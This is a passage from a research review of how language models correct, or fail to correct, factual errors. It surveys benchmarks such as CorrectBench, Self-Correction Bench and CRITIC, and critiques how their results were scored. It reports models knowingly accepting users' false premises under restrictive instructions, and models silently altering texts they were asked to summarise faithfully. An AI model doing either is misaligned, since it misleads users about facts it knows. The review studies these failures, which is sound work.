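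Reasoning before answering might help for a similar reason, because a model that first writes down related facts can build on them. Tie and colleagues tested this in CorrectBench, a benchmark of self-correction methods, by comparing direct answers with step-by-step answers on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. Average accuracy across nine models was 80.8% with direct answers and 83.3% with step-by-step answers, and seven of the nine improved. Answering, checking and revising gave almost the same average, 83.0%, so reasoning on the first attempt may help as much as revising. But step-by-step answers also help a model combine facts it already has, so better recall may not explain the gain.

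A researcher could separate missing knowledge from failed recall by asking for the same fact many times in different ways. A model that keeps giving the right answer has learned the fact, while one that never gives it probably hasn't, although another wording might still bring it out. Jin and colleagues did not make this distinction when they labeled the causes of failures. They put about 75% of the SimpleQA failures they labeled into a single category, "factual knowledge/recall".

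### Gains that depended on the answer key

Early studies of self-correction reported large improvements, but two of the methods, RCI and Reflexion, used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. Huang and colleagues repeated such experiments with and without the key. Each model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. For HotpotQA, the models answered 100 questions without any documents and were scored by exact match. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The table shows accuracy in percent.

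| Model and test | First answer | Revised until right, at most twice | One revision, no key | Two revisions, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Using the answer key to stop revision once an answer is correct hides the damage that revision does, because it sets the misjudgment rate to zero and accuracy can never fall. Without the key, GPT-4's accuracy on HotpotQA fell six points after two revisions. The test had only 100 questions and GPT-4's answers are partly random, so some of that drop could be due to chance.

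The results with the answer key still give some evidence about recall. GPT-4 repaired 10 of its 51 wrong HotpotQA answers (20%), and GPT-3.5 repaired 3 of 74 (4%). If these were all real corrections, GPT-4 must have had the facts for at least 10 of its errors. But exact match also gives a model credit for rewording a right answer until it matches the reference, and some HotpotQA questions have only two possible answers, such as whether the filmmakers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood have the same nationality. A model that retries only after a wrong answer can get such a question right by switching from "no" to "yes".

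Huang and colleagues concluded that models cannot reliably judge whether their own reasoning is correct. They suggested that a good original prompt already gets the model's best answer, and that asking the model to review that answer can only push it away from it. Most of their evidence concerns mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and they left HotpotQA out of their analysis of changed answers because the sample was small.

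Kamoi and colleagues, who surveyed research up to May 2024, found that some studies also exaggerated gains by giving models poor instructions for the first answer and good ones for the revision. In Self-Refine, for instance, some of the examples shown to the model before its first answer had wrong labels. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that no major study had shown, under fair conditions, that models can generally correct themselves using only their own feedback. They identify this feedback as the main obstacle, since models can improve their answers when the feedback is reliable.

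This explanation is incomplete for factual errors. GPT-3.5 corrected only 4% of its wrong HotpotQA answers even when the answer key was used to tell it which ones were wrong. Feedback such as a search result or a program's error message works better partly because it contains new information beyond whether the answer was right.

### Chain-of-verification in CorrectBench

CorrectBench seems to provide much better evidence for correction from memory. Tie and colleagues report that, with chain-of-verification, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, corrected 52.1% of wrong HotpotQA answers and made 6.7% of right ones wrong. In this method, a model answers the question, writes questions to check each fact in its answer, answers these separately, and then revises the original answer. The same model does every step without a search engine or other outside information.

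These rates barely changed overall accuracy. Claude got 88.29% of the questions right on its first attempt, so the expected change is

0.1171 × 0.521 − 0.8829 × 0.067 = 0.0019

or about 0.2 percentage points. This agrees with the reported rise from 88.29% to 88.5%. The agreement may be a coincidence, though, because the same calculation for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, predicts 51.1% where Tie and colleagues report 43.2%.

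It is also unclear whether Claude was correcting its own errors. Tie and colleagues write that they sorted "the responses of different models" into right and wrong ones before testing the correction methods on Claude. If the wrong answers came from several models, Claude may have known many of the facts from the start. The 52.1% also suggests that some of the errors were not Claude's, because a fraction needs a denominator of at least 48 to round to that percentage. Claude would have made only about 35 errors on the benchmark's 300 HotpotQA questions at an accuracy of 88.29%, unless it answered them more than once.

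The models may not have been working from memory either. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got 75.8% of its first answers right, while GPT-4 got 49% right without documents in Huang and colleagues' test. More lenient grading could explain part of this difference, but HotpotQA also comes with Wikipedia passages, and Tie and colleagues may have given them to the models. That would also explain why a method with web search, which corrected 51.3% of errors, did no better than chain-of-verification. The 52.1% is therefore not a reliable measure of what share of its own factual errors Claude can correct from memory.

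### Revising answers about single facts

SimpleQA is a cleaner test because each question is about a single fact and comes without documents. Jin and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol increasing amounts of support, none of which indicated whether its answer was right, and ran each condition three times.

| Support | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 69.4% |
| Instructions to put the answer in a marked field | 67.8% |
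| Also a new request if the field is missing or empty | 68.0% |
| Also one request to reconsider the answer | 68.8% |

Only the last step is a revision in the sense used here. It raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, or two to three questions out of 300, which was still slightly below the accuracy from asking the plain question. For Qwen3.5-9B, the same step raised accuracy from 4.7% to 5.0%, or about one question.

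Asking GPT-5.6 Sol to reconsider raised its accuracy by only 0.8 points, but this small net gain could reflect larger changes in both directions. If the model made 2% of its right answers wrong, it must have corrected about 7% of its wrong ones. If it kept all its right answers, it corrected only 2.5% of its wrong ones.

This fits the argument that the model lacks the necessary facts, but it may instead know them and have failed to recall them both times. Supplying relevant passages with every question raised Qwen's accuracy from 5% to 72%, but this doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because a passage helps whether the model lacks the facts or fails to recall them.

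Working from memory alone, models can withdraw false answers much more easily than they can correct them. When Jin and colleagues told Qwen to request any fact it did not recall, but had not yet fulfilled the requests, its wrong answers fell from 263 to 45. Its right answers also fell, from 15 to 6.

### Free answers and multiple choice

Multiple choice makes correction look easier because a model can guess the right option. CommonsenseQA has five options. Suppose a model learns from a request to revise that its answer is wrong and then picks another option at random. It has a 1 in 4 chance on the first revision and, if that fails, 1 in 3 on the second:

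chance of repair = 1 − (3/4 × 2/3) = 50%

When Huang and colleagues used the answer key to decide when to stop, GPT-3.5 corrected 57% of its initial errors, raising its accuracy from 75.8% to 89.7%. Guessing alone would have raised it to 87.9%, so most of this apparent self-correction could come from ruling out wrong answers. GPT-4 corrected only 19% of its errors, less than guessing would achieve, probably because it often kept its first answer.

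Without the answer key, revision can do more harm on multiple-choice questions than on free-answer ones. One revision halved GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, which is multiple choice, but lowered its accuracy on the free answers in HotpotQA by only one point. Huang and colleagues explain that the wrong options in CommonsenseQA often look relevant, so a request to find problems with an answer can lead the model to switch to a wrong option. The size of the drop also depends on the wording of the request. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell from 84% to 74.5% with a prompt to determine whether its answer was correct and find any problems, but only to 81.5% with a prompt to verify and explain the answer.

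Stav and colleagues compared free-answer and multiple-choice questions in newer models, using BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Revision raised accuracy on free-answer questions for all five models, by 1.4 to 11.7 points. On multiple-choice questions, it lowered accuracy slightly for two models and raised it by 1.1 to 5.8 points for the other three. The two formats were tested on different tasks, so the format may not be the cause of the difference.

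Some gains on multiple-choice tests may come from fixing the format of an answer. Across the nine CorrectBench models, chain-of-verification doubled average accuracy on GPQA, from 18.6% to 37.4%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The initial 18.6% is below that, which suggests that the models often failed to give a usable answer. A revision can correct that without any new knowledge.

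### Mathematics and the claim about weaker models

Li argued from experiments with grade-school mathematics that weaker models correct a larger share of their errors than stronger ones do. This may be because the few errors a strong model makes are the hardest to fix. However, Li's strongest model made only 30 errors, and a result about mathematics may not apply to factual errors.

Stav and colleagues' counts can be used to test the claim on other tasks. The table lists the models from lowest to highest initial accuracy, and the order is the same on all three tests. The questions used here from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) are expert-level multiple choice. They require both knowledge and reasoning, so HLE is the closest of these tests to factual questions.

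| Model | HLE: errors repaired | HLE: right answers broken | BBEH, free answers: errors repaired | BBEH, multiple choice: errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 10% | 63% | 15% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 77% | 14% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 17% | 63% | 22% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 19% | 52% | 24% | 27% |
| Gemini Pro | 16% | 27% | 9% | 25% |

Stronger models do not generally repair a smaller share of their errors. On HLE, the weakest model repaired the smallest share. The strongest model did so only on the free answers in BBEH, and even there the weakest model did not repair the largest share. A stronger model may have harder errors left, but it also has more knowledge and skill to repair them.

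The HLE results also show why a gain in accuracy does not always mean that a model has corrected itself. After revision, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on only 23% of the questions it had first answered correctly and on 12% of those it had first answered wrong. Its accuracy still rose from 11% to 13.5% because it had far more wrong answers to change than right ones. If it had ignored its first answers and guessed again, the 23% and 12% shares would be equal, so its first answers had only a modest influence on the result.

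In mathematics and logic, unlike in most factual questions, a model can check an answer without knowing it in advance. Stav and colleagues included puzzles in which a model must set variables to true or false so that a formula holds, and it can test its solution by inserting the values. On these puzzles, the five models repaired between 50% and 100% of their errors and broke very few right answers. Within BBEH, revision also helped more on tasks that two judge models rated as easy to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the rating and the average gain. Revision brought little or no benefit on tasks such as recommending a movie, which the judges rated low on both verifiability and reasoning.

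Even in mathematics, the results are mixed. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 95.5% to 89% after two revisions. In CorrectBench, chain-of-verification raised the models' average accuracy from 86.5% to 92.2%.

### Repairing claims that someone has flagged

Even when someone flags a model's false claims, the model still has to find the right facts. Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, tested a way to obtain such flags without outside sources. A model answers the same request several times, and a program breaks the answers into small facts, such as "Robert Smith, member of, The Cure". In the simplest version, each fact in the original answer gets the score

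hallucination score = 1 − (other answers that contain the fact) ÷ (all other answers)

A fact that appears in only 2 of 10 other answers scores 0.8, which marks it as suspect. The method assumes that a model repeats what it has learned and varies what it makes up, so it will miss a false claim that the model repeats every time. When the method does find an error, the other answers may contain the right fact, which would mean that the model failed to recall it the first time, or they may each contain a different invention.

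Giving the model a list of suspicious facts increased the factual content of the revised texts by 35.5% over the baseline, while a list of suspicious sentences increased it by only 10.6%. More precise flags therefore helped, as correct error locations did in Tyen and colleagues' reasoning tests. But a rise in factual content doesn't show how many errors the model corrected, because deleting false claims can also raise it. GPT-3, a 2020 model, wrote the biographies in one of the two test collections, so a newer model revising them may know facts that GPT-3 did not.

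Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, showed four models the errors in their own medical explanations, which another model had found by checking each claim against reference material. For three of the four models, the share of claims that were false or unsupported then fell. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest, did not improve, and it introduced the most new contradictions when it rewrote its explanations. The improvement in the other three has the same limitation, because a model can lower this share by removing such claims instead of correcting them. In two of the three tasks, the models also had the patient's records, so they could correct errors without relying on memory.

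In the same study, Jang and colleagues tested whether several copies of a model can correct each other. The copies have the same knowledge, but each may recall different parts of it. The study made 36 comparisons between a group of copies and a single copy. False or unsupported claims clearly decreased in four of them, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and clearly increased in eight, all with the other three models. On medical exam questions, replacing only the last member of a group of Qwen3-32B copies with GPT-5.4-mini reduced the share of claims that contradicted the references from 9.3% to 4.3%. GPT-5.4-mini may have known more medicine, or it may have been better at choosing among the claims the Qwen copies had made.

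## Why models leave errors they could fix

A model sometimes leaves a false statement in place even though it would immediately give the right answer if asked. The model either never checks the statement or doesn't use the knowledge it has to correct it, so these errors differ from those caused by missing knowledge or failed recall.

### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui designed Self-Correction Bench, released in July 2025 and later revised, to isolate this kind of failure. Suppose the question is "What is 1 + 1?" and the wrong answer is 3. In one version, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies. In the other, the user asks only the question, and Tsui puts the wrong answer in the model's reply, as if the model had written it, then lets the model continue.

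A model that corrects the error in the user's message evidently can correct it. The self-correction blind spot measures how much less often it does so in its own reply:

blind spot = 1 − (share of right final answers when the error is in the model's reply) ÷ (share of right final answers when the error is in the user's message)

A value of 0 means that the location makes no difference, and 1 means that the model never corrects errors in its own reply.

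The benchmark contains 286 trivial questions like the one above, 1,313 grade-school mathematics solutions in which GPT-4.1 planted a mistake, and 448 solutions containing mistakes that language models actually made on harder problems. Tsui tested 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. The table shows the average share of final answers they got right.

| Test | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" |
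|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The average blind spot was 64.5%, but the models differed widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B corrected only 0.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The word gives no hint of the right answer, so the models must already have been able to find it. But every item contains an error, so the test can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

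Part of the blind spot may come from models ending their replies once they have stated an answer, because the reply looks finished and nobody has asked them to check it. The 64.5% therefore measures how often models fail to correct errors unprompted, and the blind spot might be smaller if they were asked to review their answers.

### Changing only the label on a claim

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into a model's reasoning and always told the model to audit that reasoning. In some conditions, before asking for the audit, they repeated the claim character for character but labeled it as a message from the user, the output of a calculator, or an entry in a memory supplied by the system. A judge model then decided whether the response explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

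The study covered arithmetic and logic puzzles, with 30 tasks for each of 12 combinations of model and subject. In every task, the model had left a false claim uncorrected before anyone asked for an audit. Llama-3.3-70B flagged none of the false arithmetic claims in its own reasoning, but it flagged 60% when the claim also appeared as a user message and 86.7% when it appeared in the memory. In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one new label significantly raised the share of claims flagged, by 23 to 93 percentage points. In the other two, the models already flagged 67% and 77% of the claims without a new label.

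Qwen2.5-72B flagged 16.7% of the arithmetic claims at first, 23.3% when the second copy was in its own reasoning, and 70% when the copy was in the memory, so repeating the claim does not explain the effect. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors didn't help. However, putting the copy in square brackets raised the rate to 33.3%, so some of the gain comes from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text.

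Chen, Su and colleagues conclude that models can check a claim in their own reasoning but have not learned to single it out and reject it. The final answers support this. Without a new label, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B gave the right final answer in 77% and 70% of the arithmetic tasks, so they often recalculated without mentioning the false claim. The new labels made the models report more errors but did not significantly change how often they reached the right answer.

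### Lack of ability or a product of training

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. In all five ordinary collections that Tsui examined, the median example had no words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However". In two large collections of output from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, the medians were 30 and 170.

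Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. The formula slightly exaggerates this improvement because, on two of the three tests, the trained model did worse on errors in the user's message, which narrows the gap without improving self-correction. But most of the improvement is real, since the share of grade-school errors that the model corrected in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

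Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. In a small check by Chen, Su and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 flagged every false claim under every label. The most capable models now reason before they answer, so the 64.5% figure probably overstates the problem for them. Reasoning does not always remove the blind spot, though. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-30B flagged 53.3% of the false claims when they appeared in its own reasoning, and 30 percentage points more when they appeared in the memory.

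Other researchers put more weight on models' limited ability. Li attributes strong models' failures to correct themselves to the difficulty of the few errors they still make. Wu and colleagues found that small models often repeated the original mistake even after writing that they had made one.

The two sides mostly study different errors. A model makes many of its own errors because it does not know better. A planted error is often one that the model would not have made, so something else, such as training or format, must explain why the model fails to correct it. When Tsui put errors in the user's message, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65.2% of those planted in grade-school solutions but only 4.3% of 138 mathematics errors that it had made itself. The model's own errors probably came from harder problems, as a model's own errors generally do. Training and format explain much of the failure to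 correct planted errors, but probably less of the failure to correct a model's own.

### False premises in routine requests

Models also leave factual errors in users' requests uncorrected. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus to help write 300 requests that each contain a false premise. One asks for a summary of Einstein's Nobel Prize speech about relativity, although he won the prize for explaining the photoelectric effect. They gave eight models each request on its own, then up to ten longer versions of it. A longer version might add that the user is writing a thesis, wants about 50 words and needs no extra explanations.

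The suppression rate counts a premise if the model corrected it alone but fully accepted it in at least one longer version:

suppression rate = (premises corrected alone but accepted in at least one longer version) ÷ (premises corrected alone)

| Model | Corrected alone | Suppression rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% |
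| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 19.3% |

These rates are much higher than the chance that a single request will suppress a correction. In a separate test with one longer version per premise, GPT-5.1 fully accepted 30.0% of the premises and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 4.0%. If each of ten attempts had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one would succeed for 34% of the premises (1 − 0.96¹⁰), which is close to Claude's suppression rate of 31.0%.

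Limits on the answer increased full acceptance of the premises more than background about the user did. On average across six models, asking for no extra commentary raised full acceptance by 10.1 percentage points and a length limit raised it by 8.9, while describing the user and the task raised it by only 0.4. GPT-5.1 accepted 90.0% of the premises when instructed to state everything as fact without disclaimers. That instruction practically forbids a correction, so the result reflects obedience as much as carelessness about facts.

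When a model corrects a false premise presented on its own, that is good evidence that it knows something is wrong, but not that it knows the right fact. Chen, Lin and colleagues also count a refusal, or a statement that the claim cannot be verified, as a correction. The evidence is weakest for premises about software versions that did not exist, the type of premise Qwen3.5-9B accepted most often (68.4%). A model cannot know from its training what companies have released since, so it may have been unsure whether these versions existed.

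Chen, Lin and colleagues also looked for signs of knowledge inside Qwen3.5-9B. Its activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads, were almost identical at the false claim whether or not the model went on to correct it. The model also gave the claim's words about the same probabilities in both cases. The researchers infer that the model registers the error either way. However, this comparison includes no true claims, so it shows only that the longer request barely changes how the model processes the false claim.

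Their intervention is stronger evidence. They took 134 false premises that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when they appeared alone but accepted in a longer request, and calculated the average difference in activations between the two situations. Adding this difference at a middle layer while the model wrote its answer raised the correction rate from 0% to 58.2%. An instruction to check the facts raised it to only 20.5%. In a comparison with a random change, the model corrected 50% of premises with the calculated change and 10% with the random one. The intervention also lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, from 77.6% to 61.0%. The main results do not include true premises, so it is unclear how often the altered model would "correct" those.

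Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, found a similar pattern in Minerva-7B, a small Italian model. They put falsehoods about 25 facts into five kinds of prompt. The model accepted the falsehood for 18 of the 25 facts when the prompt took it for granted and asked about something else, but for between one and four when the prompt stated it and then asked for the truth.

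In 25 cases where the model repeated the falsehood, the right answer was still detectable in its activations. Removing the component of the activations that corresponded to the false word led the model to give the right answer in 11 of the 25. Removing a random component, or that of an unrelated word, corrected none. Blocking a false word forces a model to write something else, but it would rarely produce the right answer by chance. In at least some of these cases, therefore, the model had the fact, but the prompt kept the model from using it.

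### Correcting a text that should stay unchanged

A model can also correct errors it should keep. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a witness statement needs the summary to include the witness's mistakes. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced names and other entities in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with false ones, then asked models to summarize or rephrase the texts. They counted a harmful correction when the output contained the original entity and not the false one.

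They chose replacements either by using BERT embeddings to find a similar word or by having a language model pick a plausible entity of the same type. The table shows what happened to the replaced entities in GPT-4o's summaries.

| Outcome | Replacement found with embeddings | Replacement chosen by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original entity appears | 5.35% | 2.11% |
| Only the false entity appears | 10.66% | 18.71% |
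| Both appear | 0.65% | 0.86% |
| Neither appears | 83.34% | 78.32% |

The rates of unwanted correction look low mainly because a summary leaves out most details. Among entities that GPT-4o mentioned in some form, it restored the original in 32% of cases (5.35 ÷ 16.66) with the first method and 10% with the second. The embedding method may produce odder replacements, which would be easier to recognize as mistakes. When Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced only entities central to the text, GPT-4o restored 20.51% of them with the first method and 7.04% with the second.

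Larger models usually restored more entities than smaller ones from the same family, probably because they know more facts. With the first method, for example, GPT-4o-mini restored 2.81% of entities in its summaries, about half of GPT-4o's rate. But some restorations may not require such knowledge, since the rest of the text can reveal the original entity. Telling the larger models to use only the given text roughly halved their rate.

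The same model may leave a user's error alone in one task and silently fix an error in another. Most users would want neither. To be both faithful and informative, a summary could keep the source's false statement and note that it is wrong.

### How far the results apply to factual errors

The results on errors in a user's message clearly extend to facts, because the false premises and Davide and Collovà's prompts were factual. But the evidence on a model's own errors comes mainly from mathematics and logic, where a model can often work out an answer it does not remember.

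Tsui's check on real factual errors is the most direct evidence, although it covers only two small models. Tsui took false answers that the models had given earlier and presented them as if the user had written them. Qwen2.5-7B corrected four of its 76 errors (5.3%), and Llama-3.1-8B corrected 14 of its 130 (10.8%). The blind-spot formula is useless here because Tsui selected only errors that the models had left uncorrected, so their success rate in their own replies is zero by definition.

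Tsui regards these percentages as the minimum share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. But a few of the corrections could be lucky guesses, and the margin of error around Qwen2.5-7B's percentage extends almost down to zero. As for the remaining errors, the models may have lacked the facts, or they may have known them and gone along with the user.

Moving an error to the user's message therefore fixed at most about a tenth of these two models' own factual errors, far below the 91.0% average for planted errors in trivial questions. Missing knowledge or failed recall more likely explains most of the rest. Larger models know more facts, so format could explain a larger share of their errors, but neither Tsui nor Chen, Su and colleagues tested this.

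### What exact match shows when a model does not try

The failures described here cannot explain GPT-4o's 28% in ReFACT's correction test, which explicitly asks the model for a replacement.

When a test lets the model decide whether to correct a text, exact match gives an unchanged text a zero, the same score as a failed correction. Also comparing the model's output with the uncorrected text shows whether the model changed anything. In the table, the uncorrected text is "Tokyo hosted the Summer Olympics in 2020".

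| Output | Matches the reference | Matches the uncorrected text |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo hosted the Summer Olympics in 2021 | 1 | 0 |
| Tokyo hosted the Summer Olympics in 2020 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokyo hosted the Summer Olympics in 2019 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokyo hosted the Summer Olympics | 0 | 0 |
| The 2021 Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows that the model changed nothing, but not why. The model might not have learned the date, or it might have learned it but never checked the sentence. Asking the model in a new conversation when the Games took place would help distinguish these explanations. BERTScore is less useful for this purpose because unchanged text also scores high.

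Scoring only the final answer can hide an uncorrected error. In the arithmetic tasks of Chen, Su and colleagues, when the false claim appeared as calculator output, Llama-3.3-70B gave the right final answer in 86.7% of cases but flagged the claim in only 3.3%. When the claim appeared in the memory, the model flagged it in 86.7% of cases and gave the right final answer in 56.7%. Exact match on the final answer would score the calculator condition higher, even though the model's reasoning there almost always left the false claim unchallenged.

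The meaning of a match also depends on the reference answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues used exact match to test whether models answer questions faithfully from a text in which false entities had replaced the true ones, so the false entity was the reference answer. GPT-4o scored 74.0% when a language model had chosen the replacements. The matching answers would all score zero in a test of factual correction, where the reference answer is the true entity.

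For longer responses, a judge model can make distinctions that string comparison cannot. The judge in the false-premise study received a description of each error and sorted responses into four groups: explicit correction, silent correction or omission, acceptance with some doubt, and full acceptance. On 200 responses, it agreed with people on the group 86.0% of the time, and on whether the model had corrected the premise at all 93.5% of the time. But silent correction and omission share a group, so these results do not show how often a model supplied the right fact.

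## Correction with outside evidence or special training

A search result or a document can supply a fact that a model never learned or fails to recall. Thorne and Vlachos built some of the first systems that correct claims with such evidence. Their main design retrieves passages from Wikipedia, blanks out the words in a claim that seem wrong, and has a language model fill the blanks using the passages. They lacked large collections of claims with known corrections, so they trained the model to restore words blanked out of existing claims.

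If the system blanks out the wrong words, the model cannot correct the error. In "Ghost, the film was released in 1994", the system blanked out most of the sentence but kept the wrong year. The model then failed to correct the claim even with a passage that gave the year as 1990. Blanking out too much can also change what a claim is about, as when a claim about the length of Maria Theresa's reign became one about her date of birth.

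### Splitting, checking and rewriting

Systems for longer texts first split the text into atomic claims, short statements they can check separately. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model splits each sentence, replaces pronouns with names, restores missing details such as times and causes, adds necessary context, and checks that each claim is verifiable. For example, "They took place there a year late" could become "The 2020 Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo" and "The 2020 Summer Olympics took place a year later than planned".

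The system then searches for evidence on each claim, judges whether the evidence supports it, rewrites the text and checks the result. FactCorrector (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) follows this pattern. A language model estimates how likely each retrieved passage is to support or contradict each claim. FactCorrector combines these estimates into a probability that the claim is true, starting from 0.5.

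Suppose one passage contradicts a claim with probability 0.9, another supports it with probability 0.6, and both passages are certainly reliable. In this simplified case, the odds that the claim is true are

(0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.17

which corresponds to a probability of about 0.14. FactCorrector labels any claim below 0.5 false and gives the model the related passages so that it can rewrite the claim. A claim that stays at exactly 0.5 counts as unverified, and the model is supposed to remove it. The system keeps the new text only if its factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports, has risen. It repeats the process until precision reaches a set threshold or stops rising.

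### How much the evidence adds

An early experiment separated the effect of searching from the effect of revising. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer 500 questions from each of three collections, criticize its answers using Google, and revise them up to three times. In a second condition, the model wrote the evidence itself. The table shows the percentage of exact matches.

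| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, with step-by-step reasoning | 51.8 | 72.9 | 32.7 |
| Revised without search | 55.2 | 73.5 | 33.1 |
| Revised with search | 62.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 |
| Revised with search, wrong answers only | 69.6 | 80.9 | 44.3 |
| Searched while answering, no revision | 52.0 | 63.7 | 39.1 |

On average, revision raised the score by 1.5 points without search and 6.7 points with it, so most of the gain came from the evidence. Kamoi and colleagues object that a model could have searched before its first answer. Their objection applies to HotpotQA, where searching first produced most of the same gain, but not to the other two collections, where searching first helped little or made the results worse.

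Even with evidence, the model changed some right answers to wrong ones. In the fourth row, Gou and colleagues used the answer key to exclude right answers from revision. If the model otherwise made the same revisions, it corrected wrong answers to 17.8% of the AmbigNQ questions and made right answers wrong for 7.6%. That gives a correction rate of about 37% and a misjudgment rate of about 15%.

FactCorrector's results show that the value of evidence also depends on what the model learned in training. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested FactCorrector on VELI5, a collection of 17,522 questions and answers based on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Half of the answers are the forum's top-rated ones, and a language model wrote the other half with deliberate errors. The table shows average factual precision on 200 test answers before correction, after a rewrite from memory, and after correction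 with FactCorrector.

| Model | Before | Rewritten from memory | FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

FactCorrector raised precision by an average of 0.21, but rewriting from memory raised it by 0.17. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that the models had seen similar Reddit texts in training. On biographies that ChatGPT had written, rewriting from memory lowered precision for two of the four models, while FactCorrector raised it for all four. Models probably remember less about individual people than about popular science questions, so a search helps them more with biographies.

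The precision scores favor FactCorrector, because the program that computes them also finds the errors and decides whether to keep a rewrite. In a more independent check, which covered only 30 tasks, people found that FactCorrector had corrected 67.4% of the wrong claims but failed to preserve 27.7% of the right ones. Answers averaged 2.3 wrong and 4.4 right claims, so it fixed about 1.6 errors and lost about 1.2 correct statements per answer. Losing a correct statement is less harmful than making it false, but factual precision doesn't measure the loss.

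In another test, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave the system 100 true claims for which both supporting and conflicting texts existed. A judge model found that the output kept the original meaning in 87% of cases with Mixtral, 78% with Granite and 60% with Llama. When the models rewrote the claims from memory, only 17% to 30% kept their meaning, so the evidence also helped the models preserve the meaning of true claims.

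FactCorrector also generated VELI5's corrections, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues call "ground-truth corrections". Using them as reference answers for exact match or BERTScore would reward a model for repeating FactCorrector's mistakes.

### Evidence that systems miss or ignore

Finding the right evidence is a large part of the task. Thorne and Vlachos's best system corrected 68.9% of claims when given the right evidence, but only 48.9% when it retrieved the evidence itself.

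A false claim can mislead the search for evidence. *Mask-to-Correct+* (Santra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "One Dance was by a Mexican". A search method based on matching words returned a text about the Mexican Hat Dance, while two other methods retrieved evidence that "One Dance" is a song by the Canadian rapper Drake. *CounterRefine* (2026) deliberately includes a draft answer in the search query to find evidence about that answer, then keeps or revises it.

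In *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to compare sources of evidence on 819 news summaries. They tested chain-of-verification and RARR, a similar method whose prompts include worked examples. A judge model rated the factuality of the results on a scale up to 100.

| Source of evidence | Chain-of-verification | RARR |
|---|---|---|
| The model's memory | 45 | 62 |
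| Best search engine | 50 | 60 |
| Original news article | 63 | 67 |

Vladika and colleagues conclude that correction needs external search, but these scores support that conclusion only for chain-of-verification. RARR did slightly better from memory than with any search engine. It also did worse with passages from full web pages than with the short extracts that Google and Bing display, apparently because many of the passages were irrelevant. Both methods scored best when given the original article, so part of the weakness comes from the search rather than from using evidence.

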